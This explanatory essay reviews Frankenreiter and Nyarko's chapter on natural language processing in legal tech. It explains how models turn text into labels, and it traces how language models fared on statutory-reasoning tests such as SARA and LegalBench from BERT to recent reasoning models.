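# Frankenreiter and Nyarko on Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech

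## The chapter and how software predicts from legal text

Legal tech is software that does or supports legal work, from sorting the documents in a lawsuit to estimating who will win it. Much of it depends on natural language processing (NLP), methods that let computers process human language and extract information from it. The legal scholars Jens Frankenreiter and Julian Nyarko explain how these methods work in *Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech* (2023), a book chapter for readers without a technical background. They also ask how much of a lawyer's job the methods could take over. They expected software to do well at sorting documents but to fail, for the foreseeable future, at tasks that need legal reasoning.

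Frankenreiter and Nyarko are law professors who work with statistics and large collections of text. Nyarko teaches at Stanford Law School, where he studies contracts with computational methods and co-chairs the school's AI initiative. Frankenreiter is the Treiman Professor of Law at Washington University in St. Louis School of Law and works on business and contract law. Their chapter is in *Legal Tech and the Future of Civil Justice*, an open-access volume that David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford edited and Cambridge University Press published online in February 2023. The book grew out of an online conference that Stanford held in early 2021. According to the programme, Stanford Law School's *Legal Tech and the Future of Civil Justice*, Frankenreiter and Nyarko spoke in the first session, on 10 February.

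The chapter is best read as an account of the technology in about 2021, because its evidence is older than the publication date suggests. The most advanced system Frankenreiter and Nyarko try out is GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, and their footnotes still list some articles as "forthcoming 2022". Nyarko had already published the same GPT-3 exchange in August 2021, in the law section he wrote with Peter Henderson, Lucia Zheng and four others for *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a little over two months before the book, and plays no part in the argument.

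The chapter's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. Engstrom (2023) explains in *Introduction Civil Justice at the Crossroads* that the first part of the volume has three chapters on what holds legal tech back. Ben Barton covers the rules on who may practise law, John Armour and Mari Sako cover how law firms organise themselves, and Frankenreiter and Nyarko cover the technology. Frankenreiter and Nyarko discuss two uses in depth: document review (sorting the documents in a lawsuit by labels such as "relevant" or "privileged") and outcome prediction (estimating who will win a dispute). They chose these two uses, which sit at opposite ends of the range of legal thinking, for that contrast, and they warn that their conclusions may apply differently elsewhere. They mention contract analytics only in passing.

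### Why text is the problem

NLP matters to lawyers because most of the information that reaches them is what Frankenreiter and Nyarko call unstructured text, meaning text whose organisation does not readily map onto categories already known to matter for the task. Examples include judicial opinions, statutes, briefs, contracts and witness testimony. A client questionnaire with a fixed set of possible answers is structured, and a program can usually process it without NLP. Tax software, for instance, asks a series of closed questions and computes the bill from the answers.

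Few legal jobs allow that shortcut. A lawyer deciding whether a new client's case is worth bringing needs the facts, which come from the client's own account, contracts and perhaps some depositions. She also needs to know how courts treat similar cases, so she reads statutes, regulations, earlier decisions and treatises. She needs both to roughly estimate the case's chances. Reviewing documents and drafting agreements also begin with reading. Other legal work, such as negotiating and examining witnesses, tends to start with documents too.

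Frankenreiter and Nyarko write that early NLP worked from the top down, with linguists and other experts writing complex sets of rules by hand for the computer to follow. Since the 1990s, in their account, most NLP has worked from the bottom up, using statistical methods to find patterns in large amounts of example text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026) gives a more complicated history. Statistical ideas came first, in the late 1940s and 1950s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon was already asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Hand-written symbolic rules then dominated from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Statistics returned by way of speech recognition, through work that Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began in the 1970s. Both accounts describe a shift from hand-written rules to statistics, which matters for law because nobody has to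 write down what makes a document privileged if a program can learn it from examples.

### Step one: turning text into numbers

Frankenreiter and Nyarko describe prediction from text as having two steps. First, a language model converts the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Then a classifier, a program that assigns labels, uses those vectors to make the prediction.

Frankenreiter and Nyarko use "language model" broadly, for everything from simple word counts to GPT-3. Jurafsky and Martin reserve the term for a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, so a plain word count would not qualify. The broad sense is useful here because it includes both crude and sophisticated ways of doing the first step.

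The crude way to turn text into numbers is called "bag of words". Frankenreiter and Nyarko illustrate it with three sentences that could come from a privacy policy: "We protect your data", "We safeguard your data" and "We expose your data". The three sentences use six different words, so each becomes a list of six numbers, with a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each word it doesn't.

| Sentence | we | your | data | protect | safeguard | expose |
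|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We protect your data" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "We safeguard your data" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "We expose your data" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One way to compare two sentences is to count the columns in which both have a 1. The sentences with "protect" and "safeguard" share the three words *we*, *your* and *data*, and so do the sentences with "protect" and "expose". The cosine, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of shared words by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Each vector here contains four 1s, so its length is √4 = 2, and the cosine for every pair is 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

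The numbers reflect that all three sentences concern how somebody handles the reader's data, but they put a synonym and a near-opposite at exactly the same distance. In a privacy policy, that one word determines whether the company has made a promise or admitted to a breach. Word counts also omit word order, so "the buyer sued the seller" and "the seller sued the buyer" have identical counts.

Newer models are designed to produce vectors that reflect meaning. They rely on distributional semantics, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Frankenreiter and Nyarko illustrate this with an invented word, *quari*. A reader who hears people talk about taking a quari to the mechanic or driving fast with one on the highway soon suspects, without being given a definition, that a quari is a vehicle, because the word appears where people would otherwise use *car*.

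A program can represent each word as a vector of numbers, now called an embedding, which works like a point in a space with many dimensions. The program places words that appear in similar contexts near each other. With good embeddings, "We protect your data" should be close to "We safeguard your data" and further from "We expose your data".

This is a little harder than the chapter suggests. *Protect* and *expose* fit the same slot in the same sentence, so the neighbouring words don't distinguish them. A model has to learn the difference from the wider text, where exposed data is presumably mentioned alongside hackers, fines and lawsuits more often than protected data is. This is one reason these models need so much training text.

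The vectors come from training a program to predict words. The program takes a passage of real text, predicts a missing word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual word would score higher next time. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Once the program predicts *car* or *motorcycle*, but not *cat*, after "I was driving fast with my", it has in effect placed *motorcycle* nearer to *car* than to *cat*. The training also captures grammar, since *drove* is likelier than *drive* after "Yesterday, I". It even captures a little law, since a program that completes "The plaintiff sued the" with *defendant* has recorded that most cases have both a plaintiff and a defendant.

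Frankenreiter and Nyarko simplify when they write that GPT-3 and BERT, a model from Google, both train by repeatedly guessing the next word. GPT-3 does, but BERT does not. Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018) that their program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text at random and predicts them from the words on both sides. It usually replaces the chosen token with a blank, but one time in ten it substitutes a random token, and one time in ten it leaves the original in place, because blanks will not occur in the texts that people later want to analyse. BERT also trains on pairs of sentences by predicting whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs it did, and in the other half it was picked at random from elsewhere.

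This difference affects which legal tasks each model suits. In "The ___ sued the defendant", a model that works only from left to right must predict the missing word from *The* alone, while BERT can use the rest of the sentence to predict *plaintiff*. A model that uses both sides suits sorting finished documents, because the whole text is available. GPT-3's left-to-right method suits writing, where the next word does not exist yet.

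The two models also differ greatly in size. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The chapter puts GPT-3's training text at almost half a trillion words, which is slightly off. Brown and colleagues had about 499 billion tokens available and used 300 billion in training, repeating the sources they thought best and leaving part of the rest unused.

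### Step two: turning numbers into labels

A lawyer cannot learn anything from a vector alone, so the second step connects vectors to the labels she cares about. In this step, called supervised classification, people label some examples and a program uses them to label new ones.

Suppose a company has to hand over 100,000 emails in a lawsuit but may hold back any that are privileged, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. Lawyers read 2,000 of the emails and mark each one as privileged or not. These emails and their labels are the training data. A language model turns each email into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a learning algorithm finds which patterns in those numbers go with which label. For example, the name of an outside law firm may be a strong sign that an email is privileged, and a lunch invitation may be a sign that it is not.

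The other 98,000 emails are unlabelled and serve as the input data. The same language model turns them into vectors. The classifier, which is never given a definition of privilege, then assigns each email the label that best fits the patterns it found in the sample.

In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s David Engstrom Explores the Impact of Legal Technology on Civil Justice*, an interview about the book, Engstrom names this kind of review as the main place where civil litigation already uses machine learning. The program predicts the label that a human reviewer would probably have attached, which is not necessarily the correct one. If the lawyers who marked the sample misunderstood the rules on privilege, the program will reproduce their misunderstanding 98,000 times.

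Good vectors help a classifier handle words that are missing from its labelled sample. Suppose the sample contains *protect* and *expose* but never *safeguard*. A classifier working from word counts can learn to treat the first two differently, because each has its own column in the table, but it learns nothing about *safeguard*. A classifier working from learned vectors can treat *safeguard* much like *protect*, because their vectors are close together. This saves real money in law, where the people qualified to label examples may charge hundreds of dollars an hour, according to the law section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which Nyarko co-wrote.

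Results outside law suggest how much it can help. In one test, Devlin and colleagues had BERT judge whether one passage of text implies another, a task with only about 2,500 labelled examples. The larger version of BERT scored 70.1%, against 61.7% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

With BERT, the two steps partly merge, a possibility that Frankenreiter and Nyarko leave to a footnote. The user adds one small layer to the finished model and then continues training the whole thing on the labelled examples, a procedure called fine-tuning. For each document BERT produces a summary vector *C*, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version. The new layer holds a table of weights *W* with one row per label, and the model computes

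P(label) = softmax(*C W*ᵀ)

The new layer multiplies the document's numbers by the weights for each label, adds them up into one score per label, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Sorting emails into privileged and not privileged takes one row of 768 weights for each label, or 1,536 weights in total. Fine-tuning also adjusts the 110 million parameters of the underlying model, so the vectors change to suit the task.

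In theory, outcome prediction works the same way. The documents are descriptions of past disputes, each labelled "plaintiff won" or "defendant won", and the input is a new client's account of their dispute.

The chapter teaches readers to label data and train a classifier, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard approach to NLP problems until 2019. That year, they write, researchers began to type a request, or prompt, and let the language model continue the text, so there was already another way to get a label from a language model when the book appeared.

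GPT-3 made prompting a practical alternative to the two-step method for many tasks. Brown and colleagues put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, and changed none of the model's parameters. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on one set of trivia questions this way, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. However, the prompt and answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens, and the average US Supreme Court opinion is around 4,700 words long, so sorting long legal documents by prompt was not yet realistic. Short questions did fit, and Frankenreiter and Nyarko simply typed one in to test whether GPT-3 could apply a rule of contract law.

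## Why the authors expected document review to work and legal reasoning to fail

Frankenreiter and Nyarko base their argument on how many different facts can decide a case. When only a few facts matter, a program can learn which ones from labelled examples, without being given the legal rule. When almost any fact could matter, no set of examples is large enough, and the program needs some understanding of the rule itself.

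Frankenreiter and Nyarko use document review as their example of an easy task, because a small set of cues usually shows whether a document is privileged or relevant. They compare it to a standard exercise in NLP research, predicting the sentiment of social media posts from their text. Privilege can be subtler, since a company's own lawyers also give business advice, but the lawyers who label the sample have already made those judgments.

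### A speed limit and a duty of care

Predicting who will win a legal dispute can be just as easy if the law is simple enough. Frankenreiter and Nyarko imagine a universal speed limit of 50 miles per hour and a program that predicts whether drivers will succeed in challenging their speeding tickets. The program is trained on descriptions of past challenges and their results. Drivers whose files contain "sixty mph" mostly lost, while those with "thirty mph" did better. Given enough cases, the program learns that the odds change sharply at 50 without being told the limit. It may also learn to adjust for whether the police measured the speed by radar or by following the car. Few other facts matter, so a large collection of past cases will include almost every combination of the facts that do.

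Under negligence law, a person who injures somebody by failing to take reasonable care has to pay compensation, and what is reasonable depends on the situation. Lawyers call a provision like this a standard, and a provision like a speed limit a rule. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, illustrate the difference with a spill on the floor of a grocery store. The law requires the store to take reasonable care under the circumstances, rather than setting a deadline of, say, three minutes to clean it up.

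The same standard also covers icy steps, loose dogs and botched surgery, and nobody can collect training data on every way people might carelessly hurt each other. A program trained on supermarket cases might learn that "wet floor" and "no warning sign" help the plaintiff, but that is little use in a dog bite case.

Frankenreiter and Nyarko conclude that a program would here have to do the equivalent of legal reasoning. It would need what they call a legal ontology, a structured representation of legal concepts and how they connect. For example, a program might represent the fact that a plaintiff's chances improve when a precaution would have been a small burden and a serious loss was likely without it. Law textbooks express this idea as the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

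B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and *L* is the loss from that accident. Suppose a shop could have put out a warning sign for $5, and that without the sign there was a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, far more than $5, so the shop was negligent. The same calculation works for a dog owner who did not fix a gate. The two files may have hardly a word in common, but a program that could find the burden, the probability and the loss in both could predict cases unlike any in its training data.

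### The evidence from tax law

The chapter's main evidence that language models could not build or use such an ontology comes from a test on US tax law. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the test, called SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They simplified nine sections of the federal tax code, on matters such as marriage, dependents, deductions and employment, so that the sections refer only to one another. For each subsection, they wrote one short case in which it applies and one in which it does not, and a law professor checked that the cases were coherent and plausible. This produced 276 yes-or-no questions. Another 100 cases ask how much tax somebody owes.

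Some of the provisions are simple. For example, a person who is legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married. Others require the reader to consult other provisions. One replaces "$600" with "$750" in two other paragraphs for a person who is neither married nor a surviving spouse, so the reader has to find those paragraphs and apply them with the new figure. Holzenberger and colleagues point out that such a rule appears only once in a statute, while language models mostly learn from patterns that recur across many texts.

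They trained BERT and several simpler programs on 176 of the yes-or-no cases and tested them on the other 100. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The programs scored between 47% and 55%, with a margin of error of about eight points, so none clearly beat guessing. A version of BERT that read the facts and the question but not the statute scored highest. With the statute added, BERT scored 49%, or 53% when training also adjusted its top layer. Extra training on 900 million tokens of court opinions did not help either.

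Holzenberger and colleagues translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, and the resulting program got every case right. The contrast with language models mattered to Frankenreiter and Nyarko because an expert could write down the ontology, but a language model could not derive it from the text. Researchers have since used SARA's tax-amount questions to test systems that try to build the ontology themselves, as in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025).

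However, the chapter slightly misdescribes the experiment. It presents SARA as a test of how much tax a person owes and reports that adding the statutes did not improve performance. That result comes from the yes-or-no questions. On the tax-amount questions, BERT was not given the statutes, because all nine sections together were too long for it, so it had to estimate each bill from the facts alone. A tax lawyer would struggle with that too, especially since the simplified sections no longer give the same answers as the real code.

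Holzenberger and colleagues scored tax-amount answers on only 20 cases and counted an answer as correct if it was off by less than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever was larger. Always answering $11,023 got four right. The versions of BERT got between one and four right, and the best of the other programs got five.

A bigger problem is extending these results to larger models. Frankenreiter and Nyarko cite SARA when they write that performance does not appear to increase significantly with the sophistication of the language model. Holzenberger and colleagues had similarly suggested that simply applying a large-scale language model would not help, but they had not tested one. They used the smaller version of BERT, and GPT-3 has roughly 1,600 times as many parameters. BERT did no better than older, cruder methods in their experiment, but every program scored close to chance, so there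 was no trend from which to predict how a far larger model would perform.

The programs also had very little training data, and Holzenberger and Van Durme (2021), in *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges*, blamed the poor results on this shortage. They divided the task into smaller steps and used the Prolog program to produce about 210 times as much data for one step. Their best version of BERT then reached 59% on the yes-or-no questions.

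The test cases come in 50 pairs, each with one case where the provision applies and one where it does not. This version gave the same answer to both cases in 39 pairs and got both right in 10 of the other 11. Holzenberger and Van Durme suggest that it was guessing on the 39 pairs and had understood the 10. The result was modest progress, but it was published almost two years before the chapter and pointed to a cause of failure that more data might fix. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) also attributes BERT's failure mostly to scarce data, and adds that later results on SARA suggest that model size matters.

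SARA also doesn't fit well into the contrast between speed limits and negligence. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that SARA's statutes were edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, so they are much closer to a speed limit than to a duty of reasonable care. The failure on SARA is therefore weak evidence about vague standards. It supports the narrower claim that the models of 2020 could not read an unfamiliar rule and apply it after seeing only a few examples.

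### The million-dollar Toyota

Frankenreiter and Nyarko also tried a larger model themselves, asking GPT-3 about liquidated damages, a sum that the parties to a contract agree on in advance as compensation for breaking it. US courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is high enough to work as a punishment.

When asked whether liquidated damages clauses are enforceable, GPT-3 correctly answered that they generally are unless the sum is "exorbitant or unconscionable". The next question described a contract for the sale of a Toyota Corolla that required the seller to pay one million dollars if the car was late. The car was late, and GPT-3 answered that the buyer should receive the full million because the buyer had lost a million dollars by not getting the car on time.

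Frankenreiter and Nyarko then made the question almost trivial by calling the amount "exorbitant" in the description of the contract and including the rule that exorbitant sums are not enforceable. GPT-3's output still awarded the million, on the grounds that the amount was not exorbitant because the parties had set it themselves. That reasoning would prevent courts from ever striking down a liquidated damages clause, since the parties always set the amount.

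The GPT-3 queries are better evidence than SARA in one respect, because GPT-3 was a large model and the prompts included the rule. But there were only three queries, with one published answer each, and the prompts contained none of the worked examples that Brown and colleagues had used to get good results from GPT-3. Frankenreiter and Nyarko say they did not mean the queries as a scientific exploration of GPT-3's limits.

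Nyarko and his co-authors had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same exchange when they first published it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They wrote that legal briefing and reasoning were probably beyond the models of the time but appeared to be "within the future realm of possibilities". In the chapter, Frankenreiter and Nyarko use the exchange to support the view that the current direction of NLP "may run orthogonal" to what predicting legal disputes requires. A few answers from one model are too little evidence to choose between these two outlooks.

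ChatGPT, a newer model, did somewhat better than GPT-3 within weeks of the book's publication. Zhang, Schilder and colleagues (2023), in *Making a Computational Attorney*, asked it the Corolla question. Like GPT-3, it awarded one million dollars, but it added "unless that amount is found to be unreasonable". They then told it that a new Corolla costs between $20,000 and $30,000. ChatGPT replied that the price was not relevant, and a few sentences later said that a court could reduce the damages if they were excessive compared with the buyer's losses. Zhang and colleagues saw a sign of "preliminary legal reasoning" in this, but ChatGPT still had not connected the price of the car with the size of the penalty.

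### Whether patterns in text can capture a legal standard

Both pieces of evidence fit Frankenreiter and Nyarko's general view that training on text teaches a language model whatever the patterns of words contain. That is enough to write like a five-year-old, they argue, but a lawyer also has to apply rules to facts, find regularities in past decisions, distinguish a new case from precedent and invent arguments. In their view, this takes information that is "not a mere reflection of linguistic patterns". Of these skills, SARA and the Corolla questions tested only applying rules to facts.

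Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, takes nearly the opposite view of negligence, the chapter's example. People judge what is reasonable by intuition, using habits of thought they would struggle to put into words. Arbel argues that LLMs are well placed to pick up these habits because they train on the human conversation the habits come from.

To test this, Arbel repeated with LLMs an experiment that the law professor Christopher Jaeger had run on ordinary people. Jaeger's participants read about accidents in which somebody had skipped a precaution, and rated how negligent that was on a 21-point scale. In the descriptions, either 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and it was either cheap or expensive. Participants rated skipping a common precaution 4.98 points more negligent than skipping a rare one. They rated skipping a cheap precaution only 1.1 points more negligent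 than skipping an expensive one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Arbel gave the same cases to seven LLMs, each case in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The LLMs' ratings differed by 9.71 points between common and rare precautions, and by 4.41 points between cheap and expensive ones.

The LLMs exaggerated both effects, but they put them in the same order as people did. Frankenreiter and Nyarko thought a program would need an ontology partly to take account of the burden of a precaution, but the LLMs responded to that burden without being given one. The experiment also raises a problem for the ontology, because an expert who wrote the Hand formula into a program would have left out the fact that mattered most to Jaeger's participants, and in the United States a jury of ordinary people often decides whether somebody was negligent.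 Still, Arbel compared ratings of invented cases, which is much easier than predicting verdicts in real ones.

Similarly, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some LLMs considered both the wording and the purpose of a rule when they judged whether somebody had broken it, even in newly written cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the chapter's statement that existing algorithms are "notoriously bad" at extracting abstract rules from text, although the chapter was describing much earlier models.

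Patel and colleagues found more mixed results. They asked 26 LLMs 25 questions about reasonable amounts and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. The LLMs' answers were mostly within the human range but varied much less. For example, most gave 24 hours as the answer when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, as if the standard were a fixed rule. On some questions, the LLMs' answers were far from the typical person's. The median answer for how many days the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 for the LLMs and 10 for the people.

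Judges add a difficulty that no ontology would remove. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares how LLMs and human judges apply a legal rule and a legal standard. Its results could mean that some of the judges used the flexible standard as cover for an outcome they thought fair, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. A program that applied the law faithfully would wrongly predict the decisions of such judges. Frankenreiter and Nyarko concede in a footnote that judges, juries and political trends can also affect how a court treats a case.

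### What they forecast

Frankenreiter and Nyarko thought that fully automating most legal services might well be "decades away", but added that the abilities of future AI are famously hard to predict. They did not rule out that "robo-judges" and "robo-lawyers" would one day dominate.

Frankenreiter and Nyarko expected NLP to be most useful in the short to medium term for work that involves little legal reasoning. For the foreseeable future, they expected software to fail at tasks that depend heavily on legal reasoning, "save for any significant changes in how language models operate". They do not say what would count as a significant change, so a defender of the forecast could treat almost any later success at these tasks as an exception.

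Frankenreiter and Nyarko also suggested that many legal tech applications might not benefit much from general improvements in language processing, and that real progress might take a concentrated effort on legal reasoning. This claim is easier to test, because it would be weakened if general-purpose models became good at legal reasoning without such an effort.

Until then, Frankenreiter and Nyarko expected legal experts to define which factors matter and how each affects the outcome, and NLP to check whether those factors are present in a particular case. In a negligence claim, for instance, a lawyer might specify burden, probability and loss, and the software would search the client's documents for evidence of each.

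The table shows where Frankenreiter and Nyarko expected automation to be easier or harder. They state some of the reasons themselves, and the rest follow from their argument.

| Type of task or area of law | Expected difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Lower | Few cues matter, and lawyers can label examples |
| Routine cases with similar facts | Lower, if there is enough representative data | Past cases contain the patterns that decide new ones |
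| Law that changes often, such as environmental law | Higher | Past cases may reflect rules that no longer apply |
| Complex areas with many aspects | Higher | Facts can combine in too many ways |
| Areas where most disputes settle | Higher | Few decided cases are available to learn from |
| Appeals | Higher | They produce many new and unforeseen situations |
| Predictions that need an explanation | Higher | The program has to give legal reasons as well as a result |

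Frankenreiter and Nyarko note that people seldom go to court when the law is clear, so the routine disputes that should be easiest to predict often leave no record for a program to learn from.

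## Tests of legal reasoning from 2023 to 2026

In the month the chapter came out, a newer model did much better on SARA, the set of invented tax cases on which BERT had done no better than guessing. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave the yes-or-no cases to text-davinci-003, then the most capable version of GPT-3. Their best prompt contained the relevant section of the tax code, the facts and the question, with no worked examples. GPT-3 answered 71 of the 100 test cases correctly with this prompt but only 38 when the statute was removed, whereas including the statute had not helped BERT.

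The score of 71 slightly overstates the model's performance because it came from the best of ten ways of prompting it. The other nine scored between 38 and 65. When the prompt included ten worked examples with hand-written reasoning, GPT-3 got 57 right whether or not it had the statute.

GPT-3 also did badly on statutes that could not have been in its training data. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates short statutes out of nonsense words. In one of them, subsection (b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or chastiles, and subsection (c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or frestes. Given that Alexis is a portle, GPT-3 wrongly answered that subsection (b) applies to her. On these simplest statutes, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to between 66% and 70% when each definition listed three or four terms instead of two.

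OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) ran it on all 376 SARA cases. This time the prompt contained all nine sections of the statute. GPT-4 got 67% of the 276 yes-or-no cases right. On the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax, it came within $1 of the correct figure in 31, within 1% in 46 and within 10% in 76.

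Blair-Stanek and colleagues reviewed the 22 cases in which GPT-4 was off by at least 10% and found that it had misread the statutes in all of them and made no arithmetical errors. Its most common mistake was denying people a personal exemption in years when the law still allowed one.

### Exact answers and expert help

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* used a stricter measure in 2025, counting a tax amount as correct only if it matched the true figure to the nearest dollar. With the statutes in the prompt, GPT-4.1 got 48 of the 100 amounts right, OpenAI's o3 got 56 and GPT-5 got 76.

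The same experiments also tested a division of labour close to the one Frankenreiter and Nyarko had recommended, in which experts define the legal factors and software looks for them in the facts. Here the experts' part was the existing Prolog version of SARA. For each new case, the system picked the five most similar of the other 99 cases and showed the model how the experts had coded them. The model then coded the facts of the new case in the same way, and a Prolog program applied the rules and calculated the tax, so the model never had to interpret the statute.

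With this help, GPT-4.1 got 87 amounts right and GPT-5 got 86. The recommendation was therefore a good one, but it helped the weaker model far more. GPT-4.1 gained 39 cases and GPT-5 only 10. GPT-5 also gave fewer wrong amounts, 9 with the experts' code compared with 24 when it worked alone. With the code, it gave no answer in another 5 cases, which is safer than a wrong answer on a tax return.

In a further variant, the models had to code both the statutes and the facts, with no expert examples. GPT-4.1 got 39 cases right, GPT-5 got 53, and o3 got 75, well above o3's score when it answered directly. Frankenreiter and Nyarko had doubted that a language model could derive a legal ontology from text, but o3 turned the statutes into formal rules that gave the right answer in three-quarters of these cases, although SARA's statutes are unusually short and clear.

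The most recent results, from September 2026, are in Sadowski and Chudziak's *Solving Versus Verifying*, which tested six models on 91 of the tax-amount cases and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10%. The four models that reason step by step before answering (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) scored between 89% and 97%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly, scored 30% and 18%.

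The test's format probably explains much of those two low scores. The models had to return a single number, so a model that did not reason internally could not work through the calculation step by step. GPT-4 was able to write out its steps in 2023 and scored 76% on the same measure, and GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be worse at tax than GPT-4.

Scores on SARA are easy to misread because researchers have used so many measures. The table compares results on the same measure, although the 2026 figures cover 91 cases instead of 100.

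| Counted as correct | GPT-4 in 2023 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Within about $1 | 31% | 76% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Within 1% | 46% | 81–90% (four reasoning models, 2026) |
| Within 10% | 76% | 89–97% (the same four, 2026) |

Sadowski and Chudziak then altered the facts. In some cases they added a sentence that contradicted another, so that a couple filed their taxes both jointly and separately in the same year. They told the models to return no answer if the facts did not settle the question, but the four reasoning models still gave the original answer 63–76% of the time, without noting any problem. When asked in a separate prompt only to check the facts, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. They could usually detect contradictions, but did not check for them while calculating. Clients often contradict themselves, so this weakness may matter more in legal practice than a few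 more percentage points of accuracy.

### Are reasoning models the "significant change"?

Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, are the obvious candidate for the exception in Frankenreiter and Nyarko's forecast. The 2025 experiments allow a fairly clean comparison between reasoning models and ordinary chat models, because they include pairs built on the same base model.

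| Base model | Chat version, exact amounts out of 100 | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 13 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 9 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 22 | 74 |

Model size cannot explain these very large gains. But a reasoning model still writes one token after another, as GPT-3 did. It differs in its training and in how much it writes before giving an answer. Progress on SARA also began earlier, with the GPT-3 and GPT-4 results of 2023. A strict reader of the forecast could say that language models operate as they always have and that the forecast was wrong about this kind of task.

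It seems fairer to accept Frankenreiter and Nyarko's exception, but the exception does not support their other prediction, that real progress might take a concentrated effort on legal reasoning. The reasoning versions in the table came from a project that trained models on long chains of thought for harder quantitative problems, and nobody had to build them for law. Tax is the area of law where mathematical training should help most, but GPT-4's large errors were all misreadings, so better arithmetic alone would not have fixed them.

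### Could the models have memorised the answers?

SARA's cases and answers have been free to download since 2020, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI knew about them. In the livestream that introduced GPT-4, the presenter pasted in a SARA case word for word, along with SARA's simplified statutes, and praised GPT-4 for calculating a tax bill of $10,597.68. That matches SARA's answer but is wrong under the real tax code, because the simplified statutes leave out the lower rates that applied from 2018.

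Blair-Stanek and colleagues repeated the demonstration and got the same figure. When they restored the missing rates to the prompt, GPT-4 changed its answer to $6,216.72, which is correct under the real law. The change suggests that GPT-4 had not merely memorised the answer to this case.

Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 tests provide broader evidence on whether models had memorized the answers. In 78 cases, they removed a figure needed for the calculation, such as somebody's income. A model that had memorized the original answers could still have given them, but no model did so more than 1.3% of the time. This was partly because the models could decline to answer, but Qwen3.7-Plus declined in only 27% of these cases and still gave the original answer in less than 1%.

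Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because a model's training may have included these nine sections, or very similar problems, even if it did not memorise any particular answer. The nonsense statutes that GPT-3 handled poorly would be a better test for the effect of familiarity than SARA.

### LegalBench

Frankenreiter and Nyarko also complained that law lacked benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In August 2022, half a year before the chapter appeared, Nyarko and his collaborators had invited lawyers and legal scholars to contribute tasks to one. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) presented the resulting collection of 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some are older datasets, such as SARA, that the team rewrote as short prompts. Others use documents that scholars had labelled for their own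 research but never released, and contributors wrote the rest for *LegalBench*.

LegalBench divides legal reasoning into six kinds, which roughly follow the way American law schools teach students to analyse a problem.

| Kind of reasoning | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this post on a legal advice forum raise a question about welfare benefits? |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court? |
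| Rule-conclusion | Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern the contract? |
| Rule-application | Explain why. |
| Interpretation | Does this clause allow one party to audit the other's books? |
| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a judicial opinion define a term? |

Distinguishing between conclusion and application is useful because a model can reach the right result without giving a reason. The Uniform Commercial Code covers the sale of goods, so a full answer about the bike has to mention that a bike is a good. An answer that only restates the rule and names the right law counts as correct but lacking analysis.

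Almost three-quarters of LegalBench's tasks are interpretation tasks, many of them about a single contract clause, so a model's average over the whole benchmark mostly measures how well it reads clauses. The 89–97% that Sadowski and Chudziak report on tax-amount cases is also a recent LegalBench result, since they took their 91 cases from LegalBench's version of SARA.

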